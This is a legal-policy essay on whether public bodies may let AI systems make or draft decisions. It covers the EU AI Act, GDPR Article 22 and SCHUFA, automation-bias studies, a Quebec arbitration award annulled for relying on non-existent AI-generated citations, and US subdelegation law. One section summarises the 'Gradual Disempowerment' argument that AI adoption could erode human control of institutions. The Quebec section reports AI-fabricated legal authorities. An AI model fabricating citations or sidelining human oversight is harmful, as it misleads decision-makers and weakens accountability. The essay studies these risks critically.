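The most recent authority, Marchetti's *European Union* (2026), a survey of EU law on automated decisions, is mainly sceptical. Marchetti holds that machine learning cannot give the specific reasons that the law normally requires for a decision, but sees the EU's AI Act as providing a substitute. Article 14 requires that a person be able to oversee a high-risk system and override its output. Article 86 entitles the person affected to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the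 decision. The high-risk list includes systems that authorities use to assess whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, which probably covers a hardship tool for overpayments. The Act does not treat frozen models differently, since it defines AI as a system that "may" adapt after deployment.

Even if this means that the legislature accepts learned models in public decisions, provided somebody supervises them, the Charter still limits what it can allow. The legislature could delete "pre-determined" from the passenger directive, but an ordinary regulation cannot remove the Charter right to an effective remedy, on which paragraph 195 also relies. Marchetti also accepts that the Act's safeguards have to fit the Charter, and doubts that oversight will work well, because people tend to trust machines too much and few officials have the technical training.

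On balance, the objections are stronger if the model decides alone. In France, it would probably comply with the ban on self-revising systems but fail the duty to explain. If an official decides with the model's help, the French ban no longer applies, but the Court's concern about pointless review remains unless she can reach her own view from the letter.

Limiting the language model to extracting figures from the letter and the bills avoids most of these problems. The director keeps her written rule of €100 a week after rent and heating, and an ordinary program does the subtraction. Anyone can check the figures against the documents, so this counts as execution even though nobody understands the model's inner workings. The Sénat's proposal would probably have required a person to establish the figures first. Claimants whose hardship does not show up in the figures would still need an official,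 as under *British Oxygen*.

Freezing a model also works only until someone replaces it. If the supplier switches to a newer version, or an engineer rewords the instructions, the office may start deciding the same letters differently. Unless the office's contract fixes the version and someone tests each replacement before use, the way it judges hardship will change without its control or validation. The French Council had this danger in mind, and it can arise even with a model that does not learn while in use.

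## SCHUFA: when a recommendation counts as the decision

An office can avoid both the German bar on automating discretion and the French bar on self-revising systems by having an official sign the result. EU data protection law seems to allow the same workaround, but the Court of Justice limited it in December 2023, in a case about a woman who was refused a loan.

### The score and the loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to pay their debts. It sorts each person into a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as the others in the group have. It calls the resulting probability a score.

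According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

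After the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges noticed that if only the lender had made a decision, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Meroni companies had faced the same problem. The judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be a decision.

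### How a probability became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

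The regulation does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To assess the effect on OQ, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks draw "strongly" on the score and refuse the loan in almost all cases where it is too low. They concluded that the score affected her significantly and that producing it was itself an automated decision under the article.

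The judges looked for human involvement at the point where SCHUFA produced the score and found none. A bank employee may well have looked at OQ's application afterwards, but that mattered only as evidence of how closely the bank followed the score. As a further reason, the judges cited the Wiesbaden court's worry that, if the score were only preparatory, a company could escape Article 22 by splitting the work between two firms.

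As a result, Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless one of the exceptions applies, and the person affected does not have to invoke the prohibition. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then returned to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides an exception. That court had already doubted that it does, because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their production.

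The CJEU also held that any law authorising automated decisions must at least let people get a human to intervene, put their own point of view and challenge the result. This applies to national statutes such as the Finnish and Austrian ones wherever they cover decisions of this kind about people.

A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a finding of fact. Suppose another lender refuses only half the applicants with low scores, because its staff interview them and often decide to lend anyway. SCHUFA has done the same calculation, but may not have made a decision. Whether a scoring company complies with Article 22 therefore depends on how its customers behave, which it may not know.

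The case also covers less than "recommendations count as decisions" suggests. It involved three parties, and SCHUFA scored people for its own business. If a benefits office runs its hardship program itself, or a contractor runs it on the office's instructions, the office can be made to explain the whole process, so there is no gap in accountability between two firms. The DataGuidance note *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner nonetheless saw a wider lesson, and compared AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies. On either view, the office has to say whether its own official decides anything when she signs.

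### Authority, competence and all the relevant data

The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and the competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a program's output and have no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

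These requirements are easy to meet on paper. A benefits official's job description may allow her to overrule the program, but she has little real authority if her manager asks her to justify every override and never asks about approvals. She may know the law on hardship well and still lack competence if she does not know that the program ignores relatives who live with the claimant. "All the relevant data" has to include what the program never received, such as the claimant's letter. If she sees only the program's summary, she can check it for consistency but not for omissions.

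A Dutch dispute shows how a court can apply the test. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that in three of the four cases, the court held that Uber had not proved meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The burden of proof probably mattered most, because drivers cannot see what reviewers do and would almost always lose if they had to prove that the review was a rubber stamp.

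### Two amendments, one of them in force

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend both the GDPR and the AI Act, under the name Digital Omnibus.

The Commission's version of Article 22 replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases where such decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, read this as a move away from the general ban. The exceptions stayed, so the new wording would have changed the law less than its tone suggests. The change for contracts was more practical. Someone can currently argue that automation was not "necessary" because a person could have decided just as well, but that argument would fail under the proposal. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied this change to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened the company's position.

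The proposal has changed several times since. The EU's data protection authorities asked for clarification in February 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed signs that the member states would leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, kept Article 22 worded as a right but still stated that a decision may be automated even if a human could make it. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states agreed their position in October 2026, and talks can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own. For now, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it.

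The change on contracts would make little difference to a benefits office, which acts under a statute. A proposed limit on requests for personal data could matter more. Under the May draft, an authority could refuse a request if it can demonstrate abusive intent, such as a deliberate intention to burden public authorities. OQ's case began with a request for her data, and a claimant who suspects that nobody read his letter would also start by asking for the office's records. An office with something to hide might be tempted to call his request abusive.

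The AI Act has its own rules on human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement resembles the 2018 guidelines, but it applies even where a person undoubtedly makes the decision.

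These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for tools such as credit scoring and benefits assessment, but National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For now, an office in the EU whose staff approve an AI system's proposals must comply with Article 22 and its national law, but has no specific duty to guard against automation bias.

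### Do people correct the machine?

The best-known experiments with officials predate the spread of language models. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three from the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whoever gave it. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither a greater tendency to follow the algorithm nor a greater tendency to follow advice that matched a stereotype.

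The paper calls the habit in the second experiment selective adherence, and suggests that the civil servants avoided it because the Dutch scandal over discriminatory fraud profiles was fresh in their minds. The result on automation bias shows that people did not trust a machine more than an expert, but they may have trusted both too much. If an official accepts a machine's mistake, it hardly matters to the claimant whether the official would have accepted a human colleague's mistake too.

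Studies of newer systems have found that people often trust them too much. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The training evidently did not protect them well, although with 44 participants the size of the effect is uncertain.

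People in other settings made fewer mistakes of this kind. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on identification tasks in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong advice. The estimated chance of following the wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

People can also rely on a machine too little. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without. Yet GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Presumably some doctors saw a better answer from GPT-4 and kept their own. If the same happens with debt waivers, an official's review meets the legal requirement but makes the decisions worse.

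In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as an AI system's. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when corrections took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. Office software often creates this difference in effort by requiring one click to approve a recommendation and a form to override it. The form is justified because claimants are entitled to an explanation, but approvals affect them just as much.

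Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who are paid by the task and have no stake in the answer. The four that found no bias all used experts doing work that suited them. The evidence that experts show the bias in their real tasks was much weaker.

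That is a reason to expect more of officials than of crowd workers, but not to stop worrying about them. An expert in a study knows that researchers are watching and usually has a handful of cases, while an official has a queue. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people skip independent checks most when their attention is already stretched. The 2026 paper adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible, an effect that a bare score does not have.

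Two remedies for over-reliance have some support. According to the research collected in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A screen that highlights the sentence in the letter about the brother should therefore be more useful than three polished paragraphs on why the claimant must pay. The other remedy is to make officials decide before they see the recommendation, which works because they then have their own view to compare with the program's. But it also loses most of the time saved, which is usually why the office bought the program.

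### Two hundred approvals a day

Suppose an official in the benefits office approves 200 recommendations on debt waivers a day and spends two minutes on each. That takes 400 minutes, which leaves 50 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day for everything else.

In two minutes she can read a one-page letter of about 300 words, which takes a little over a minute. She can use the rest to check that the letter belongs to this claimant, compare one or two figures with a payslip, and notice that the letter mentions a brother whom the program's summary leaves out. She can't go through three months of bank statements, phone the claimant about a missing document or look up how the office treated similar cases. She has little time to consider whether an unheated flat counts as hardship if the guidance doesn't settle it. She may have authority and competence, but unless the files are very thin,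 she has not considered all the relevant data.

Two minutes would be plenty for payments from the table, just as an hour was enough for the Commission to check the price in the Banco Popular sale.

Her override rate is hard to interpret because an override takes longer than an approval. To override, she has to go back to the file and write reasons. If that takes 12 minutes instead of 2, her 50 spare minutes allow at most five overrides a day, or 2.5% of her cases, however many mistakes the program makes. If the program is wrong in 10 cases out of 200, she will let at least five mistakes through even if she spots them all.

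| Overrides in a month of 4,000 waiver cases | What the number suggests |
|---|---|
| None | Nobody is reviewing, unless independent checks show that the program is almost never wrong |
| 20 (0.5%) | She may be catching only glaring errors, such as the wrong claimant's letter |
| 100 (2.5%) | She has reached the limit of her working day, so the number says little about the program |
| 1,600 (40%) | She is deciding for herself, but cannot be writing proper reasons at this pace |

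Even a respectable override rate does not prove that an official is exercising judgement. Suppose two officials each review 200 recommendations a day, ten of which are wrong, and each overrides five, a rate of 2.5%. The careful one overrides five of the wrong ones. The other knows that a rate of zero attracts questions, so he overrides five at random and catches, on average, one wrong recommendation every four days.

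The office can tell the careful official from her colleague by planting errors. If a supervisor changes one recommendation a day to make it clearly wrong, each official will see about 20 in a month. The careful one should find most of them, while her colleague will find one or none. The supervisor has to correct the planted cases before the letters go out, and the staff ought to know that the tests happen. The office can also have other officials decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendations. If they disagree with the program in 8 cases out of 100 and with each other in only 3, the program is probably departing from the office's own practice in about 5. An official who overrides one case in 200 is then missing most of these departures.

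The direction of the overrides also matters. If nearly all of them change "waive" to "collect", and most of the claimants affected have foreign names, she is exercising a kind of judgement, but it is the selective adherence that the Dutch experiment found. The overall override rate would not show this pattern.

No court has set a percentage that separates a recommendation from a decision. In the SCHUFA case, it was enough that a low score led to a refusal in "almost all" cases, but a careful reviewer would also agree with an excellent program almost every time. A judge would learn more from the evidence used to prove fettering, such as how long the reviewer spends on each case, and from whether she has caught planted errors.

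### Many small steps

Officials usually reach 200 approvals a day gradually. In the first year the program drafts answers, and each official handles 40 cases a day and reads every letter. The drafts are good, so the next budget assumes 80 cases, and a later one assumes 200. Experienced staff retire, and their replacements have never decided a waiver without a draft. The supplier then retrains the program on recent decisions, most of which are the program's own earlier recommendations, signed by an official. Nobody has proposed giving the waiver power to software, and a court could not have struck down any single step.

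*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in this way, even if no AI system seizes power or deceives anyone. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep enough of them willing. As AI takes over the work, institutions have less reason to pay attention to people. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, and those who hold back lose to competitors who don't. The changes also reinforce each other, for example when companies that depend less on workers use their wealth to influence the law. In the end people might still have their votes and legal rights but be unable to change much with them, and the paper argues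 that this could become irreversible.

A good reply is that people can hand over work without handing over control. British ministers have left nearly all their decisions to civil servants since long before the Carltona case, and Parliament can still hold the ministers to account. If AI systems do what their users ask, people can also use them for supervision. The director could use one program to look for waiver decisions that contradict her guidance, and a claimants' charity could use another to draft appeals. The director could also legally switch off the hardship program tomorrow. On this view, the danger is that systems won't do what people ask, or that a few people will control all of them, and gradual adoption adds little to that danger.

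The reply is right that delegation can be reversible, and its historical example is fair. But ministers could keep control partly because civil servants understood the work and could object, resign or tell a newspaper. The director's power to switch the program off is of little use once nobody in the office knows how to judge hardship. There is some evidence that such skills fade or never form. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on people using language models for knowledge tasks, which found that those who got fluent help felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least.

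Kulveit's argument relies heavily on competition, which is also weaker in a benefits office than in a business. No rival office will take its claimants if it is slow. But the finance ministry wants the savings, and a budget cut is hard to reverse once the staff have gone. The director can keep her options open by having officials decide a share of the waivers, perhaps one in twenty, without any recommendation. At 200 cases a day, that means reading ten letters in full, which takes a few hours of staff time.

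## The Quebec arbitrator who let AI write his reasons (2026)

On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Cour supérieure du Québec annulled an arbitration award in a Montreal case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), because the arbitrator had delegated his power to decide. The award dismissed a claim for about C$1.2 million and relied on legal authorities that did not exist. Apparently nobody had checked the text, including the arbitrator who signed it. When an official approves a program's proposal with a click, by contrast, her office can at least argue that she read it first.

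In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private person settle their dispute, and they mostly give up the right to appeal. The arbitrator's power therefore comes from a contract, while the benefits director's comes from an Act. Only some of the judge's reasons depend on that difference.

### A missed deadline and five footnotes

Centre de Santé Osman houses adults on behalf of a public health authority, now part of Santé Québec. The home claimed C$1,225,000 for a period when it had places available but the authority had sent nobody to fill them. A national agreement between the health minister and ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, gave a home 90 days to notify the authority in writing of a dispute. The authority said it had given its final refusal on 3 November 2021. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024.

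Counting the days was pure execution. The 90-day deadline ran from the refusal and expired on 1 February 2022, so the notice was two and a half years late. Deciding whether the deadline was valid was harder, because Quebec's Civil Code forbids people to agree on a limitation period different from the statutory one, which was three years here. The parties had picked the arbitrator from a list of ten names. He heard them for half a day in July 2025, and a month later upheld the deadline and dismissed the claim.

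His own analysis had five footnotes citing authorities. The first cited a law article that nobody could find. The next three cited court decisions that did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The last cited an arbitration award, but SOQUIJ, Quebec's public legal publisher, confirmed that there was no such award. A real decision with a similar number did involve a 30-day deadline, but that deadline came from the Labour Code, not a contract.

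In Quebec, a judge may not annul an award merely because it is wrong. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the deadline was contrary to public order, but the judge replied that an error of law would not be enough. The Court of Appeal had in any case upheld a similar clause, which gave building contractors 120 days to notify a claim. Real case law therefore supported the outcome, but not the arbitrator's reasoning, because he had treated the deadline as a "forfeiture" clause, which the judge thought only legislation could create. Anyone who had looked up the cases would probably have had to rewrite the award, even if the claim still failed.

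### Why the power could not pass to anyone else

The Code of Civil Procedure lists the only grounds for annulling an award, and the use of AI is not among them. But a judge may annul an award if the arbitrator seriously breached the agreed procedure. The judge must consider how much the breach damaged the integrity of the arbitration and affected the result. Justice Sheehan therefore had to show that deciding in person was part of the procedure.

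The judge reasoned that people choose an arbitrator for expertise, experience and availability, so they may expect that person to make the decision. He regarded writing reasons as part of deciding. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. The judge added that a decision-maker who enters details of a case into an AI tool may breach that duty too. He also relied on public confidence in arbitration and on the delegatus maxim, which he took from a Supreme Court of Canada ruling about a committee with statutory powers.

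He accepted that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and translators, get help with citations, work from notes the lawyers prepared, and consult colleagues. Others may even help with the drafting, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for it and nobody could conclude that someone else had taken over writing the reasons.

The rule that one may delegate execution but not discretion would not have given such a clear answer, because this arbitrator had almost no discretion. The national agreement barred him from changing its terms, and only the authority and the association together could extend the deadline. Whether the deadline was valid was a question of law, which in theory has one right answer. If the rule protected only the freedom to choose between lawful outcomes, he could arguably have left the question to software.

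But answering the question was not execution either, because two competent people could read the same texts and disagree. The judgment records that an arbitrator in another dispute on the same issue had reached a different result. The judge did not allow independent judgment to be delegated, and independent judgment is also what triggers the presumption in *Morton*, the Canadian salmon case. So at the benefits office, a question such as "does this payment count as income under the Act?" may need a person even though the Act gives nobody discretion over it.

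### Writing reasons as part of deciding

The judge quoted the Quebec Court of Appeal, which had said that anyone with a judicial function knows how often a first impression turns out to be wrong when they try to give reasons for it. He also cited *Baker* (1999), in which the Supreme Court of Canada listed better decisions among the benefits of written reasons.

Suppose a benefits official leans towards refusing a debt waiver because the claimant's bank statement shows €3,000. When she starts to explain why he can afford to repay, she has to write that the money is his. She checks and finds that it belongs to his disabled brother and arrived in the account the week the brother moved in. If she had typed "refuse, has savings" into a language model, it would have produced a fluent paragraph about the savings, and she would have had no reason to check whose money it was.

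This argument rests on judges' experience, and the judges cite no measurements to support it. An official could also find the mistake by reading a draft critically, although the experiments on over-reliance suggest that many people would miss it. *Baker* is also less strict than the quotation suggests. In that case, a woman facing deportation had asked to stay on humanitarian grounds, and the Supreme Court accepted a junior immigration officer's notes as the reasons for a more senior officer's decision. The EU's General Court likewise accepted the Commission's adoption of the Single Resolution Board's reasons for the Banco Popular sale.

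So public bodies may sometimes adopt reasons that somebody else wrote. The junior officer in *Baker* had at least examined the file and formed a view, and a court could ask her about it. Her notes are therefore better evidence of actual thinking than a paragraph a program wrote to fit an answer it had been given.

The argument also matters more in some cases than in others. If a claimant has left out a payslip, an official learns nothing by writing the sentence that asks for it. If the question is whether an unheated flat amounts to hardship, she may not know what she thinks until she has tried to write it down. In cases like that, an office could ask her for two or three sentences of her own and let a program turn them into a letter. If that added three minutes to the two she already spends on each file, she could handle at most 90 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day instead of 200, which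 an office that bought the program to save time may not want.

### What the false citations proved

Nobody testified that the arbitrator had used AI. Santé Québec argued that the judge needed expert evidence to conclude that he had. The judge answered that a civil court requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. None of the authorities behind the arbitrator's reasoning existed, and the judge inferred from this that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

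These are two separate findings, and the evidence for the second is much stronger. The arbitrator cited five sources that nobody can find, so he had not checked them, but that does not show that software reached the conclusion. He could have decided after the hearing and then asked a chatbot, or an assistant who used one, to find supporting cases.

A comment has since appeared under the arbitrator's name below *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), a report on the Quebec legal news site Droit-inc, though it is not certain that he wrote it. The commenter maintains that he wrote the whole award alone and had finished the reasoning before he added references that had been "offered" to him. He admits that he had no formal way of checking them and trusted the help he had asked for, but does not say whether that help came from a person or a program. He also says that his duty of reserve kept him from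 correcting the record in court.

An unsworn comment carries little weight against a judgment, but the story is plausible, and if it is true, "delegation" is the wrong word for what happened. The award would still be open to challenge. The arbitrator had written that the Court of Appeal "confirms" the validity of such clauses, and a reader would take that as a reason for the result. The judge thought a party could reasonably believe that a closer check would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. On the commenter's version, the judge would probably still have found a serious breach, but he would have had to describe it as a failure to verify.

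*Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG, says the judge concluded that the arbitrator had gone beyond using AI as an aid because his reasons cited no sound authorities at all. It also traces the ruling to the parties' right to be heard. That is doubtful, because Osman and ARIHQ had withdrawn their argument on that right at the hearing, and the judge mentions the principle only in passing.

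### Chinook: proof that an officer decided

Santé Québec cited two Federal Court rulings with the opposite outcome, *Haghshenas* (2023) and *Pjetracaj* (2025). In both, applicants complained that Canadian immigration officers had used Chinook on their cases. This Excel-based program gathers information from the immigration department's case system into one view. According to the department, it contains no AI and no decision-making algorithm, and officers always examine everything an applicant has submitted.

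Justice Sheehan distinguished these cases because their evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. That is fair, but it leaves out part of *Haghshenas*, where the judge also reasoned that a court reviewing an official's decision should ask whether it was reasonable, whether or not AI had been involved. On that approach, a court would uphold a reasonable decision even if a program had contributed heavily to it.

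The department's description is also weaker evidence than it appears, because applicants cannot watch officers read their files, just as the Uber drivers could not watch the company's reviewers. A log showing that the officer opened the applicant's letter before refusing would be better evidence. A benefits office can easily keep such a log, but the arbitrator worked alone and, if the comment is genuine, believed that he could not give evidence at all.

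### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

In Australia's *Pintarich* case, the lack of a human conclusion worked against the taxpayer, who could not hold the tax office to its computer-generated letter. A tax officer had typed details into a template, and the resulting letter named a lump sum that supposedly included the interest on the taxpayer's debt. He paid it, but the office later demanded more interest. The majority sided with the office because the officer had never concluded that it should waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with machines that decide without any human mental process.

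The Australian majority and the Quebec judge both asked whether a person had reached a conclusion. This freed Osman from an award that the Quebec arbitrator had not properly thought through, and it freed the Australian tax office from its own letter. Under both rulings, a benefits office could disown a letter that waived a debt by mistake, and a claimant could attack a letter that refused a waiver without anyone having thought about it. But only the office knows which letters a person considered, so it could stay silent about careless refusals and reveal the lack of thought only when a careless waiver cost it money.

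The cases also differ in practice because Pintarich never had a decision to enforce, while the Quebec award was binding until the judge annulled it. The parties had only three months from receiving the award to apply for annulment. It was dated 8 August 2025, and they filed on 5 and 6 November. If they had looked up the footnotes a few weeks later, the award would probably have stood despite its invented cases.

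### Is software too rigid for discretion?

The judge listed a lack of discretion among the risks of using AI in court. Citing a handbook chapter on robot judges, he wrote that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, and that this rigidity is incompatible with discretionary decisions. His description suits a payment table or the Italian program that assigned teachers to schools, but it poorly describes a language model, which is what he thought the arbitrator had used.

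He described AI better in the next subparagraph, on bias, where he explained that it works statistically and reproduces whatever seems most probable in the context. His own court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (Superior Court of Québec, 2025) comes closer still, describing language models as designed to understand instructions in plain language and generate coherent text. Nobody programs such a model to refuse every claimant with €3,000 in the bank, and if it receives the letter about the brother, it will very likely discuss the brother.

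A language model can give the same circumstance different weight from one letter to the next, which is closer to the opposite of rigidity. The director can make up for a rigid program by listening to exceptions, but that does not help when a model treats everything as a possible exception.

Along with the claim about rigidity, the judge made the more careful claim that AI algorithms generally cannot take account of human values whose application varies with the circumstances. Current models can write sensibly about such values. Researchers could test whether the models weigh them as well as an experienced official does, but the judgment refers to no such test. This doesn't weaken the annulment, which did not depend on the passage. But a lawyer who cites the passage against a language model in a benefits case should expect the office to reply with examples of the model making exceptions.

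### Reasons with real citations

Justice Sheehan added several limits. An award is not set aside merely because it contains wrong references or because the arbitrator used AI as a drafting tool. If the use was minimal or concerned a less important point, a court might uphold the award after weighing the breach against its effect. On an appeal or in judicial review, where the court can examine the decision itself, a decision that is free of error or reasonable might be upheld despite the breach, but he did not have to settle that question.

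The last limit matters most to public officials, because people usually challenge their decisions through appeal or judicial review. Osman may have won partly because the judge could not consider whether the award was right. A claimant refused through the same kind of process might lose in a Canadian court because the refusal was reasonable anyway. English judges were stricter in *Barnard*, where the dock workers' suspensions were void because the wrong person had imposed them, regardless of what the men had done.

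The judge also did not rule on AI-written reasons that are accurate. If the arbitrator had used a better tool, which cited the real case about building contractors, and had signed its text after two minutes, the parties would still not have received the judgment of the person they chose, and the arbitrator would not have tested his first impression by writing. But the judge relied on the false citations to find both delegation and an effect on the result. The principle against delegation would cover this hypothetical award too, but without false citations the proof would be missing.

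Commentators disagree about whether an arbitrator may use AI to draft an award. *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, argues that if the arbitrator had independently verified the authorities, using AI to draft the award would not in itself have justified annulling it. *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, a note by the law firm BLG, says that assistance is permitted and delegation prohibited, but this doesn't settle whether a verified AI draft counts as assistance or delegation. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* is stricter, arguing that if AI produces the legal reasoning in the essential parts of an award, the procedure is probably not what the parties agreed to. It finds the same principle in the guidelines of several arbitration bodies, one of which forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their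 personal mandate" to an AI tool.

What the judge wrote about choosing an arbitrator and writing reasons better supports the stricter view, but the way he decided the case fits the blog's view. Verifying citations is also a fairly easy standard to meet, because an arbitrator can confirm that five cases exist without checking whether a sixth supports the opposite conclusion.

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if there were no glaring errors. At present, courts mostly find out through such errors. According to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), a database had counted 284 Canadian decisions noting problematic uses of AI by 4 November 2026, and 230 of them involved non-existent cases. Most concerned people representing themselves, so a case about a decision-maker is unusual. An AI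 tool that checked its citations against a legal database would remove this clue without reducing the reliance.

According to the Wolters Kluwer post, this appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI. The Quebec ground for annulment closely resembles grounds in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and in a model law that many countries have adopted. Judges elsewhere could therefore borrow the reasoning, although most of them also require a serious defect. The commentaries by the two law firms and the blog mention no appeal.

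Quebec's courts have adopted a stricter rule for their own judges. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that joint guidelines issued in September bar judges from using generative AI to assess evidence, determine an outcome or formulate the reasons for a decision. The ban on formulating reasons applies even when the reasons are accurate. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to find information within specified sources, and for some administrative work. The guidelines followed a press report in March that a Quebec judge's decision had also cited cases that did not exist.

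The courts' press release, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), makes clear that the guidelines are recommendations. They do not apply to arbitrators or civil servants, and they advise judges not to give AI tools their draft judgments. Until the courts have a secure system of their own, a judge who wants help rephrasing a judgment therefore has very little text that she may give the tool.

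## Outside advisers and AI-drafted rules in United States law

The Quebec judge accepted that an arbitrator may have help with drafting, as long as nobody else takes over the decision. American federal agencies get help on a much larger scale from state regulators, contractors and private companies, and at least one agency has started drafting regulations with AI. American judges first ask whether the helper belongs to the agency. An agency may usually delegate decisions that involve discretion to its own staff, but it needs permission from Congress to delegate them to an outsider.

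### Phone switches and state regulators

The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 1996 Congress tried to open local phone service to competition. It told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which network parts the established phone companies had to rent to newcomers, considering whether a newcomer would be "impaired" without them.

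Courts rejected the FCC's first two attempts. In the third, it found that newcomers serving homes and small businesses needed to rent the established companies' switches, the machines that route calls. A newcomer with its own switch had to wait for a technician from the established company to rewire each customer's line by hand, which could delay or interrupt service. This burden varied between markets, so the FCC let state regulators make exceptions. A state had to end the duty to rent out switches in any market with at least three competitors. Elsewhere, it had to judge whether competition was feasible despite a range of obstacles.

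Counting to three competitors is execution, but the states also had discretion because the FCC left them almost free to define a market, and that definition could decide the result. Suppose two competitors serve a city's centre and two others serve its suburbs. The duty ends if the state treats the whole area as one market with four competitors, but stays if the state draws two markets with two competitors each.

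The judges struck the scheme down. They held that a federal agency may pass its powers to subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but may pass them to outsiders, including state governments, only if it shows that Congress allowed it. The FCC argued that the Act did not forbid the arrangement, but the judges replied that a statute's silence gives an agency no power to subdelegate to outsiders. In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023), Stephenson recalls that the earlier cases had seemed a confusing mess to him as a young law clerk, and he credits the opinion with putting them in order.

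The judges' reason was accountability. An agency is plainly responsible for a subordinate's bad decision, but when an outsider decides badly, people may not know whom to blame. The outsider may also have different aims from the agency. The rule for staff gives much the same result as Carltona, but does not depend on a minister who answers to Parliament.

The distinction between execution and discretion comes in at an earlier stage, in deciding whether an agency has subdelegated anything. The judges accepted three uses of outsiders that do not count:

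- An agency may make an outsider's approval a condition of its own, if the two are reasonably connected. The official in charge of a protected seashore on Fire Island, near New York, gave driving permits only to people who already had one from the neighbouring town.
- An outsider may gather facts. One agency hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centres, but decided for itself which centres to certify.
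- An outsider may give advice, provided that the agency makes the final decision and does not merely "rubber-stamp" the recommendation.

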